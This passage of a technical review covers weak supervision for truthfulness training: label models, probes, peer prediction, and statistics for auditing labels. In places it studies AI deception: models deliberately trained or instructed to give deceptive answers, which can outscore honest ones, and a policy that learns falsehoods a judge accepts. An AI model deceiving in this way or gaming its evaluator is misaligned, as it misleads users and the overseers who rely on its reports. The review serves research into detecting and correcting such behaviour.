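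The alternatives did worse on factual consistency. Training on human preferences lowered AlignScore in all three models tested, by 1.2 to 11.8 points. A rule that always preferred the beam-search summary lowered it in four of eight cases. The similarity of the paired summaries also seems to matter. For BART on XSum, pairing the top summary with a randomly sampled one, which usually had quite different wording, gave a score of 72.0 instead of 86.6. But the random summaries were also far less accurate, so these pairs may have been too easy to teach the model much.

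### Label models for preferences and for factual consistency

Other studies combined more than two sources with a label model, but they trained reward models or checkers instead of a policy.

Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues applied Snorkel to general preference data in *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (2024). Their sources were simple rules, such as preferring the longer response, the one with more numbers, or the one with a more positive tone. They calibrated the label model on a small labelled set, used it to label more pairs, and trained a reward model on both sets combined.

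The combined labels were weak. On HH-RLHF, a large set of human preferences, they matched the human choice 53.0% of the time. On two smaller or cleaner datasets, the label model was right on 66.0% and 67.8% of the calibration pairs. Choosing the longer response, and tossing a coin whenever the length rule abstained, would have been right on 66.6% and 69.0%. Several of the other rules also depend on length, because longer responses tend to contain more numbers and repeat more words, so combining them partly counted the same evidence several times.

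Adding the weak labels helped most when there were few original ones. They brought no improvement with 10% of HH-RLHF as the labelled set, but with 1% they raised the reward model's F1 score from 53.1 to 54.1. The largest gain was on MT-Bench, where adding 16,522 newly generated pairs to fewer than 1,000 labelled ones raised the score from 71.2 to 78.2, though the test set had only 386 pairs. These are the best results from trying many amounts of weak data on the same test set, so they are probably somewhat optimistic. On most of the datasets, adding too many low-confidence labels made the reward model worse than it was without any.

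None of the rules checked facts. When the question was what year Nebraska joined the union, the label model ranked the response "What year?" above one that gave the correct answer, 1867.

A more recent system, PAJAMA, replaces the handwritten rules with short programs that a language model writes. *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala, 2025) describes the first version, in which GPT-4o wrote 52 programs covering structure, relevance, readability, bias, factuality and safety. Snorkel merged the programs' votes into labels for training a 2-billion-parameter reward model. On one dataset, the merged labels were 82.2% accurate, a 5.2% improvement over a majority vote of the same programs.

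The resulting reward models were much cheaper than ones trained on a language-model judge's labels, but they scored lower on RewardBench in seven of nine comparisons, one for each pairing of three training sets with three question categories. In one of the two comparisons where they scored higher, both reward models were below chance, at 41% and 38%.

In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) report better results with a newer version. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 programs, and the researchers used 500 labelled pairs to set thresholds and select fewer than twenty programs for each dataset. The programs' combined verdicts were right on 78.1% of pairs across five preference datasets, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5. This time, a reward model trained on the programs' labels did better on RewardBench than one trained on a proprietary model's labels. Combined signals beat a single strong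 one here, although the programs had the benefit of the labelled pairs. This result concerns general preferences, however, and most rubrics that can be written as code measure how a response is written more easily than whether it is true.

*WeCheck* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) is older, but its task is closer to judging truthfulness. It describes a checker trained to decide whether a generated text agrees with its source. Three existing metrics supplied the votes: one based on generating and answering questions about the text, SummaC, and a language model trained to recognise whether one text follows from another. Each metric voted only when its score was high or low enough. A Snorkel-style label model turned the votes into probabilities, and the checker learned from the more confident ones.

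The checker reached an average AUROC of 84.8 out of 100 across nine human-labelled datasets, while the metrics that supplied its labels scored between 80.0 and 81.4. It also beat two models with 11 billion parameters, despite having only 435 million. Wu and colleagues then repeated the training with other ways of combining the votes.

| Method of combining the three metrics | AUROC of the trained checker |
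|---|---|
| Snorkel-style label model | 84.8 |
| Averaging | 83.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.8 |
| Expectation-maximisation | 81.7 |
| FlyingSquid | 81.3 |
| Label model and checker trained together | 79.0 |
| No training on the metrics' votes | 80.3 |

The label model beat averaging by less than a point, and three more elaborate methods did worse than averaging. Training the label model and the checker together did worse than not training on the votes at all, although Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that this approach helps when sources are dependent. Using soft labels instead of hard ones also made little difference; hard labels gave 84.6.

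Wu and colleagues did not train a checker on the votes of one metric alone. Some of the lead that their combined-vote checker had over the three metrics could therefore come from training on real model-written text, which the metrics had lacked, rather than from combining the votes.

### Paying an answer for predicting other answers

Peer prediction is a different way to get a truthfulness signal without true labels. It comes from economics, where researchers designed it to reward people for honest reports that nobody can verify. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model, the scorer, estimates how probable each answer is before and after reading another one. An answer earns more if it makes the other answers easier to predict:

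score(Aₛ) = Σₜ Σⱼ [ log Pⱼ(Aₜ | Aₛ) − log Pⱼ(Aₜ) ]

Here Aₛ is the answer receiving the score, Aₜ is an answer to be predicted, and Pⱼ is the probability that scorer j assigns.

Suppose a scorer assigns a 60% probability to another model naming Sydney as Australia's capital and 40% to it naming Canberra. If the scorer first reads the answer "Canberra", its probability for Canberra rises to 70%. If it reads "Sydney" instead, that probability falls to 20%. When the other model did answer Canberra, "Canberra" scores ln(0.7/0.4) = 0.56 and "Sydney" scores ln(0.2/0.4) = −0.69. The scorer only has to estimate how one answer changes the probability of another, which it can do without being able to name the capital. A small model might therefore be able to supervise a larger one.

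Averaged over many questions, the score measures how much information one answer carries about the others. A model cannot add information by distorting what it believes. The method therefore guarantees that, if the other models and the scorers are honest, no model can expect to raise its score by lying, and no other stable arrangement gives the models higher scores. Other arrangements can give equal scores. For example, if all the models swapped true and false answers according to one code, and the scorer knew the code, their answers would be just as informative.

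The guarantee requires all the models and scorers to share expectations about how answers are related. A second theorem drops this requirement if their expectations come from the same population and do not differ too much, but it requires many models and scorers. With four possible answers, modest limits on those differences (both constants in the theorem set to 1), a tolerance of 0.1 and a failure probability of 5%, the formula gives a minimum of about 1,500 of each. This is a worst-case requirement, but the training experiment had four models and one scorer, so we can conclude little about it from the theorem.

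In that experiment, Qiu and colleagues first made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then had four copies of ordinary Llama answer questions on 85 subjects, with one copy instructed to deceive. A scorer with only 135 million parameters rated the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed 120,000 preference pairs. Training the less truthful model on these pairs with DPO recovered most of the lost accuracy. It worked better than training on the verdicts of a language-model judge, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

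The result is impressive for such a weak scorer, but three of the four answers in each set came from honest models, and the same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama. The result is therefore evidence that peer prediction can undo deliberate deception, but it doesn't show that peer prediction corrects ordinary mistakes.

Deception is harder to detect when more of the models being scored are deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter scorer, deceptive models scored lower than honest ones when one of the four models was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. A 360-million-parameter scorer still gave honest models higher scores when two were deceptive, and gave mixed results with three. Qiu and colleagues found more generally that smaller scorers resisted deception better. A scorer that cannot answer the question itself relies more on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer harms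 its predictions more and receives a lower score.

A more basic problem arises when honest models share a mistake, because the guarantee concerns only what they believe. In the example above, suppose three of four models sincerely answer Sydney. When each answer is scored against the other three, "Sydney" scores −0.12 and "Canberra" scores −2.08, so training would teach the wrong answer. Unlike a majority vote, peer prediction rewards agreement on an unexpected answer more than agreement on an expected one. This lets Canberra win a two-two split by −0.83 to −1.10, but the advantage is too small here to overcome a three-to-one majority.

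The results by subject fit this concern. The correlation between a model's average score and its actual accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, the subject closest to everyday factual claims. For single answers, the correlation between score and correctness also varied by scorer, from 0.19 with a 500-million-parameter model to −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter model. A developer would have to test a scorer on questions with known answers before trusting it.

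Peer prediction could be another source in a panel. But it would add little independent information if the panel already contained a consistency check and several language-model judges, because all three methods favour answers that models commonly give.

### A probe, a consistency check and retrieval together

No published study appears to have merged a probe, a consistency check and a retrieval check in one label model and then trained a policy on the result. The nearest experiment, in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), compares two of these signals, a probe and a check against documents. Three 7-billion-parameter models wrote biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. The researchers split the texts into claims, removed those that one of the checks rejected, joined the rest into new texts, and trained each model on them. The document check compared claims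 with the relevant article. The linear probe used the model's activations and was trained on the document check's verdicts about other people, works and terms.

| Texts and model | Before training | Random claims kept | Document check | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, Mistral | 29.6% | 53.4% | 69.5% | 76.6% |
| Biographies, Gemma | 25.5% | 43.3% | 57.8% | 62.1% |
| Biographies, Llama 2 | 31.6% | 42.2% | 60.5% | 65.9% |
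| Plots, Mistral | 13.6% | 52.1% | 67.5% | 70.9% |
| Plots, Gemma | 28.7% | 34.5% | 50.9% | 52.3% |
| Plots, Llama 2 | 47.4% | 50.5% | 59.1% | 59.2% |
| Medical terms, Mistral | 34.6% | 41.1% | 60.9% | 68.8% |
| Medical terms, Gemma | 43.6% | 47.9% | 54.6% | 60.7% |
| Medical terms, Llama 2 | 33.2% | 41.2% | 57.9% | 65.1% |

The figures are the share of claims that the articles supported. Training on the probe's selection gave the higher score in all nine comparisons, even though the probe had learned from the document check, which also did the final scoring, and the texts it selected were less accurate. The researchers controlled for the number of claims, but the claims that only the probe accepted were shorter and less detailed than those that only the document check accepted. Training on the probe's selection may therefore have taught the models to make claims they could get right. All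 the trained models wrote much shorter texts, and Mistral declined to write roughly 29% of the biographies after training on the probe's selection.

This complicates the case for label models, which are designed to make labels as accurate as possible. If the probe rejects a true claim that is unfamiliar to the model, a label model counts the rejection as an error and may let the other sources outvote the probe. But the rejection could be useful for training, because learning unfamiliar facts can make a model more likely to guess.

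The same study also tested something close to a unanimity filter. It trained the models on human-written articles, whose claims were assumed to be true, with and without the claims that the probe rejected. The claims left after filtering had the support of both a document and the probe. Filtering raised accuracy by 6 to 30 percentage points in eight of nine cases. In the ninth, the probe rejected every claim, so no comparison was possible. Training on the model's own text filtered by the probe alone still worked better, but the two training sets differed in who wrote them as well as in how many sources supported their claims. Nobody has yet reported the next step, applying both filters to the model's own text.

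Other systems partly combine signals. *Search-G1* (2026) merges two readings of a model's activations into one reward, but the reward concerns when the model should search for evidence. It refits both readings regularly as the policy changes, which would also make sense for a truthfulness probe. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains models to write long factual answers using a truthfulness reward model and a verifier that works from a checklist of facts. *DE-Venus* (2026), a framework for training without reference answers, recommends signals from complementary sources because a model can agree with itself and still be wrong. Neither of the last two uses a label model to estimate how much to trust each source.

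A single source can also work well if the developer turns it into a good reward. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) compared each response with retrieved evidence and gave it a binary score. Reinforcement learning with this reward reduced factual errors more than DPO or a finer-grained reward did, while preserving the model's general abilities. To show that combining signals helps, a panel therefore has to outperform a well-designed retrieval reward.

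These results suggest that a mixed panel of sources would usually train a more truthful model than a single source chosen blindly, and perhaps a slightly more truthful one than the best source. The choice of sources and the removal of doubtful pairs would probably matter more than the label model. There is no evidence that combining sources would help with popular misconceptions, and the calculations with shared errors suggest it could do harm.

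A proper test would train the same model on the same pairs several times: with each source alone, with a majority vote, with a label model, and with a unanimity filter. It should also filter each single source's labels by dropping the pairs with the closest scores, so that all the filtered sets are the same size. Each version would need several runs, because in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, repeated runs of the same training procedure had a standard deviation of up to 7.5 points, which is more than the average gain of 2.3 points in the summarisation study. Finally, the results would need to be checked by people or against documents outside the panel, with a separate score for questions on which the common answer is wrong.

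## How much does a small set of checked labels help?

Several questions in the earlier sections can't be answered from the votes alone, but a developer can settle most of them by having people check a few hundred pairs against reliable documents. Ten checks are nearly always enough to show whether a good source is better or worse than chance, but measuring accuracy and shared errors takes more checks.

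### What a few hundred checks can measure

If a source has accuracy a and people check n randomly chosen pairs, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

√( a(1 − a) / n )

With 250 checks and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 2.5 points, so the measured accuracy will fall within 5 points of the true figure about 95% of the time. That margin is 8 points with 100 checks and 2.5 points with 1,000. At the roughly $4 per biography that Tian and colleagues cite for fact-checking, checking 250 pairs of biographies would cost about $2,000. The pairs should come from different prompts, so that none of them share a response.

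The same 250 checks measure shared errors directly. In the changed example, where the probe and the consistency check were both wrong on 15% of pairs, people would find about 38 such pairs, compared with 15 if the errors were independent. Checks also show which explanation is correct in the four-source case, where two explanations fitted the votes equally well. The probe was 80% accurate under one explanation and 97% under the other, so 100 checks would find either about 20 errors or about 3.

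Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data*, measured this advantage on film reviews. Their sources were simple rules based on positive or negative words, and they used labels only to estimate the rules' accuracy. With 40,000 unlabelled reviews, the triplet method reached an F1 score of 64.8, or 68.1 when it took the median over all triplets. The table shows what labels added to the median version.

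| Labelled reviews | Labels only | Labels and 40,000 unlabelled reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 64.7 | 67.1 |
| 80 | 67.7 | 68.8 |
| 120 | 68.9 | 69.6 |
| 400 | 70.8 | 71.0 |

So 120 labels helped more than 40,000 unlabelled reviews did, which fits the earlier point that more votes cannot correct for shared errors. Chen and colleagues proved that taking the median can correct for these errors, but only with more than five sources and not too many dependent pairs. Their guarantee therefore does not cover a panel of three to five truthfulness checks.

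### Why the checks must include unanimous pairs

Correcting every disputed pair by hand would still leave all the errors in unanimous pairs. In the earlier case where all three sources followed popular belief, 10% of all labels would remain wrong. A checker is more likely to find an error in a disputed pair, since the label model in the changed example is wrong on 42% of disputed pairs and 3.9% of unanimous ones. But developers trust unanimous pairs most, and a unanimity filter keeps only those pairs for training.

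If people check 300 random unanimous pairs in the changed example, they should find about 12 errors, and the estimated error rate would have a standard error of about 1.1 points. The label model's 99.8% confidence implies fewer than one error, so the check would clearly expose its overconfidence. In the popular-belief case, the label model's confidence implies about 6 errors, but people would find about 63. If people found no errors in 300 pairs, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%.

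A sensible design therefore samples unanimous and disputed pairs separately, perhaps 300 of each, and weights the results by how common each group is. True errors are rare in the unanimous group, so a checker who is wrong on 4% of pairs would nearly double the measured error rate there, from 3.9% to 7.6%. For this reason, a second person should review every apparent error. Checkers who rely on memory may also share the misconceptions they are supposed to catch.

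Unanimous errors can be common. In *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026), Qwen3-8B answered medical exam questions eight times each. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions (59%), and 100 of those answers (13%) were wrong. On a harder set of expert-level questions, 79% of unanimous answers were wrong. Sampling one model eight times only checks whether it is consistent, so a panel of different judges should do better, but Kohli's nine judges were still wrong on 9% of the items where they all agreed.

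Wang and colleagues also tried to find these errors without labels. They retrieved documents that argued against the agreed answer and had the model answer again. The model changed wrong answers 14.0% to 26.5% of the time and correct ones 3.3% to 5.5% of the time, so the test is informative but misses most errors. *Can We Trust This Evaluation? (2026)* reports a similar difficulty with language-model judges. When at least 80% of the judges agreed, most risk measures separated wrong verdicts from right ones poorly, although the paper's own method did better.

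Wang and colleagues then used labelled questions to choose a threshold on the medical scores that would keep the error rate among answered questions below 15% with a stated confidence. The system answered 55% of the unanimous questions, with an error rate of 9.0%. Answering all of them would have given an error rate of 13.4%, also below the target, so some questions went unanswered because there was too little labelled data to establish the limit with that confidence. With more labelled questions of the same kind, the system could answer about nine in ten.

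### Correcting an average

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, combines many automatic labels with a few checked ones to estimate an average, such as the share of a policy's responses that are true. Let f be the automatic label, 1 for true and 0 for false, and let Y be the checked label. With N automatically labelled responses and n further responses that have both labels,

estimate = (1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (Yⱼ − fⱼ)

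The left-hand term is the average automatic label, and the right-hand term corrects it by the average error on the checked responses. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of 10,000 responses as true. In a checked sample of 300, it accepts 61%, but only 51% of those 300 are true. The correction is −10 points, so the estimate is 50%. Without the correction, the estimate would stay about 10 points too high however many responses the judge scored.

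*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation (2026)* gives the variance of this estimate. If θ is the true share, p the share that the judge accepts and e the share that it mislabels,

variance = p(1 − p)/N + (e − (p − θ)²)/n

For a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and with half the responses true, PPI has a standard error of 2.6 points, compared with 2.9 for the 300 checked labels alone. A tuned version gives the automatic labels less weight when they are unreliable, which lowers the error to 2.3 points here. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results (2026)* cites research finding that PPI can do worse than ignoring the judge when there are very few checked labels. The software it describes requires at least 15.

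Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the checked labels to correct the average, but it does not identify which individual labels are wrong. In randomly ordered preference pairs, the average label is already known to be 50%, so PPI is more useful for evaluating a trained policy than for repairing its training data.

### The factor-of-two limit

How many checks can a judge save? Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that n checks with a judge's help are worth at most

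n / (1 − ρ²)

checks without it, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones. In the example, ρ² is 0.375, so 300 checks are worth at most 480.

They then showed that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it evaluates. The judge then reduces the number of ground-truth labels needed by at most half, even if it scores an unlimited number of responses. Suppose 900 of a model's 1,000 responses are true, and a judge is right on 85% of both true and false ones. It rejects 85 false responses but also 135 true ones, so most of its rejections are mistakes. Here ρ² is 0.26, and the judge reduces the number of labels needed by only about a quarter.

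The theorem applies to methods that are right on average, use a uniform random sample of checked items, and do not model how the judge's errors depend on the prompt. It also assumes that each response is either right or wrong. For judges that give graded scores, Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit only for PPI. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit rises to a factor of four.

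In tests on multiple-choice questions, right-or-wrong judgements saved more than half the labels only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When GPT-4 judged chatbot answers, the saving came close to half in some cases but never reached it. Checking different groups of items separately can help, but Dorner and colleagues found that adding a judge to such a design still rarely saved more than half the labels.

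The limit may not apply to a retrieval check, because comparing a claim with a document can be much easier than recalling the fact. A probe or consistency check that depends on the policy's knowledge lacks this advantage. The limit applies only to measurement, so labels from a judge weaker than the policy may still be useful for training.

### Error rates from one model may not fit another

A tempting shortcut is to measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity once and then correct its verdicts on every later policy:

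true share = (accepted share + specificity − 1) / J

For the judge above, this gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.6 = 50%. If the policy then learns to write falsehoods that the judge accepts, and specificity drops to 50% while half the responses are still true, the judge will accept 70% of responses. The old correction then gives 67%, an apparent improvement of 17 points even though the policy is no more truthful.

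Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of failure in real data. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when judging Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 when judging Gemma 3 12B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. Tuned PPI with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overestimated the gap at 14.9 points.

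In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the judge's J did not differ clearly between them. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting J for each model with a confidence interval, and treating similar values as necessary but not sufficient for sharing a correction. A truthfulness pipeline should treat the policy before and after training as two different models.

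### Ranges for label probabilities

A label model needs probabilities for particular groups of pairs as well as an overall average. The method that Álvarez and colleagues published in August 2025 gives a range for each group's average probability without assuming that the sources err independently. It considers every set of label probabilities that fits the observed votes and the sources' error rates, which the researchers estimated from 100 labelled items. The range runs from the lowest to the highest average among these sets.

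The changed example shows how this works. Suppose people have established that the probe is wrong on 20% of pairs, the consistency check on 30% and the retrieval check on 15%. Let u be the share of all pairs on which the sources are unanimous and wrong. The votes and error rates then imply that the majority is wrong on

- 3% − u of all pairs, with the consistency check dissenting
- 4.5% − u, with the probe dissenting
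- 15% − u, with the retrieval check dissenting.

None of these shares can be negative, so u lies between 0 and 3%. Since 57.5% of pairs are unanimous, between 94.8% and 100% of the labels on those pairs are right. When the retrieval check dissents, the majority is right 33% to 47% of the time, so the developer should follow the retrieval check. The label model that assumed independence had estimated a 98.5% chance that the majority was right in those cases.

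Uncertainty about the error rates widens the ranges. With 100 labels, allowing for one standard error, they would be roughly 88–100% for unanimous pairs and 14–65% where the retrieval check dissents. These wider ranges would still be enough to show that the 98.5% was wrong. In the popular-belief case, exact error rates would put the accuracy of unanimous labels between 68% and 95%. That rules out the label model's 98.1% but is still a wide range around the true value of 79%.

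In the researchers' tests, ranges that allowed for one standard error always contained the actual label frequencies. The method's predictions had the lowest or tied-lowest log-loss, a penalty for confident mistakes, on all eight datasets. However, the comparison methods Snorkel and FlyingSquid did not use the 100 labels, and none of the datasets concerned truthfulness. The ranges are also wide when there are few sources or the group of items is small.

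### A procedure for building and auditing a pipeline

No published study has tested the following procedure as a whole. Each step is marked as based mainly on experiments or mainly on reasoning.

1. Choose unlike sources (experiments on other tasks). At least one should use evidence from outside the policy's model. In *LLMs as a Jury (2026)*, models from different families solved each problem independently, and their most common answer was up to 20 points better at picking correct solutions to contest mathematics than the alternatives, which included resampling one model. The gain may be smaller for preference pairs. Wrong answers to a mathematics problem can scatter, but a pair has only one wrong vote.
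2. Check a random sample of unanimous and disputed pairs (reasoning). About 300 of each gives useful precision. Weaver's labelled 1%, typically five to ten questions, covers too few questions to measure shared errors reliably.
3. Test for dependence (reasoning, supported by experiments). Count how often each pair of sources is wrong together and compare this with the product of their error rates. Agreement between different triplets is not enough.
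4. Compare the label model with the best single source and a plain majority vote (experiments). Two sets of labels differ in accuracy only where they disagree, so people need to check only those pairs. If the methods disagree on 10% of pairs and the label model is right on 65 of 100 checked disagreements, it is 3 points more accurate overall, with a standard error of about 1 point.
5. Run the earlier check for features that could mislead the reward, such as popularity, length and filler (reasoning). About 100 pairs per feature should be enough. If most of the labels for a feature are wrong, fix or remove them before training.
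6. Train on fixed labels, with doubtful pairs removed and a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model (experiments, mostly on single sources).
7. Check the new policy's responses (experiments). Draw a fresh sample, including responses that every source accepts, and measure each source's J again. Use PPI with these new labels to estimate how truthful the policy is. If more of the accepted responses are false than before training, replace or retrain the sources before labelling another round.
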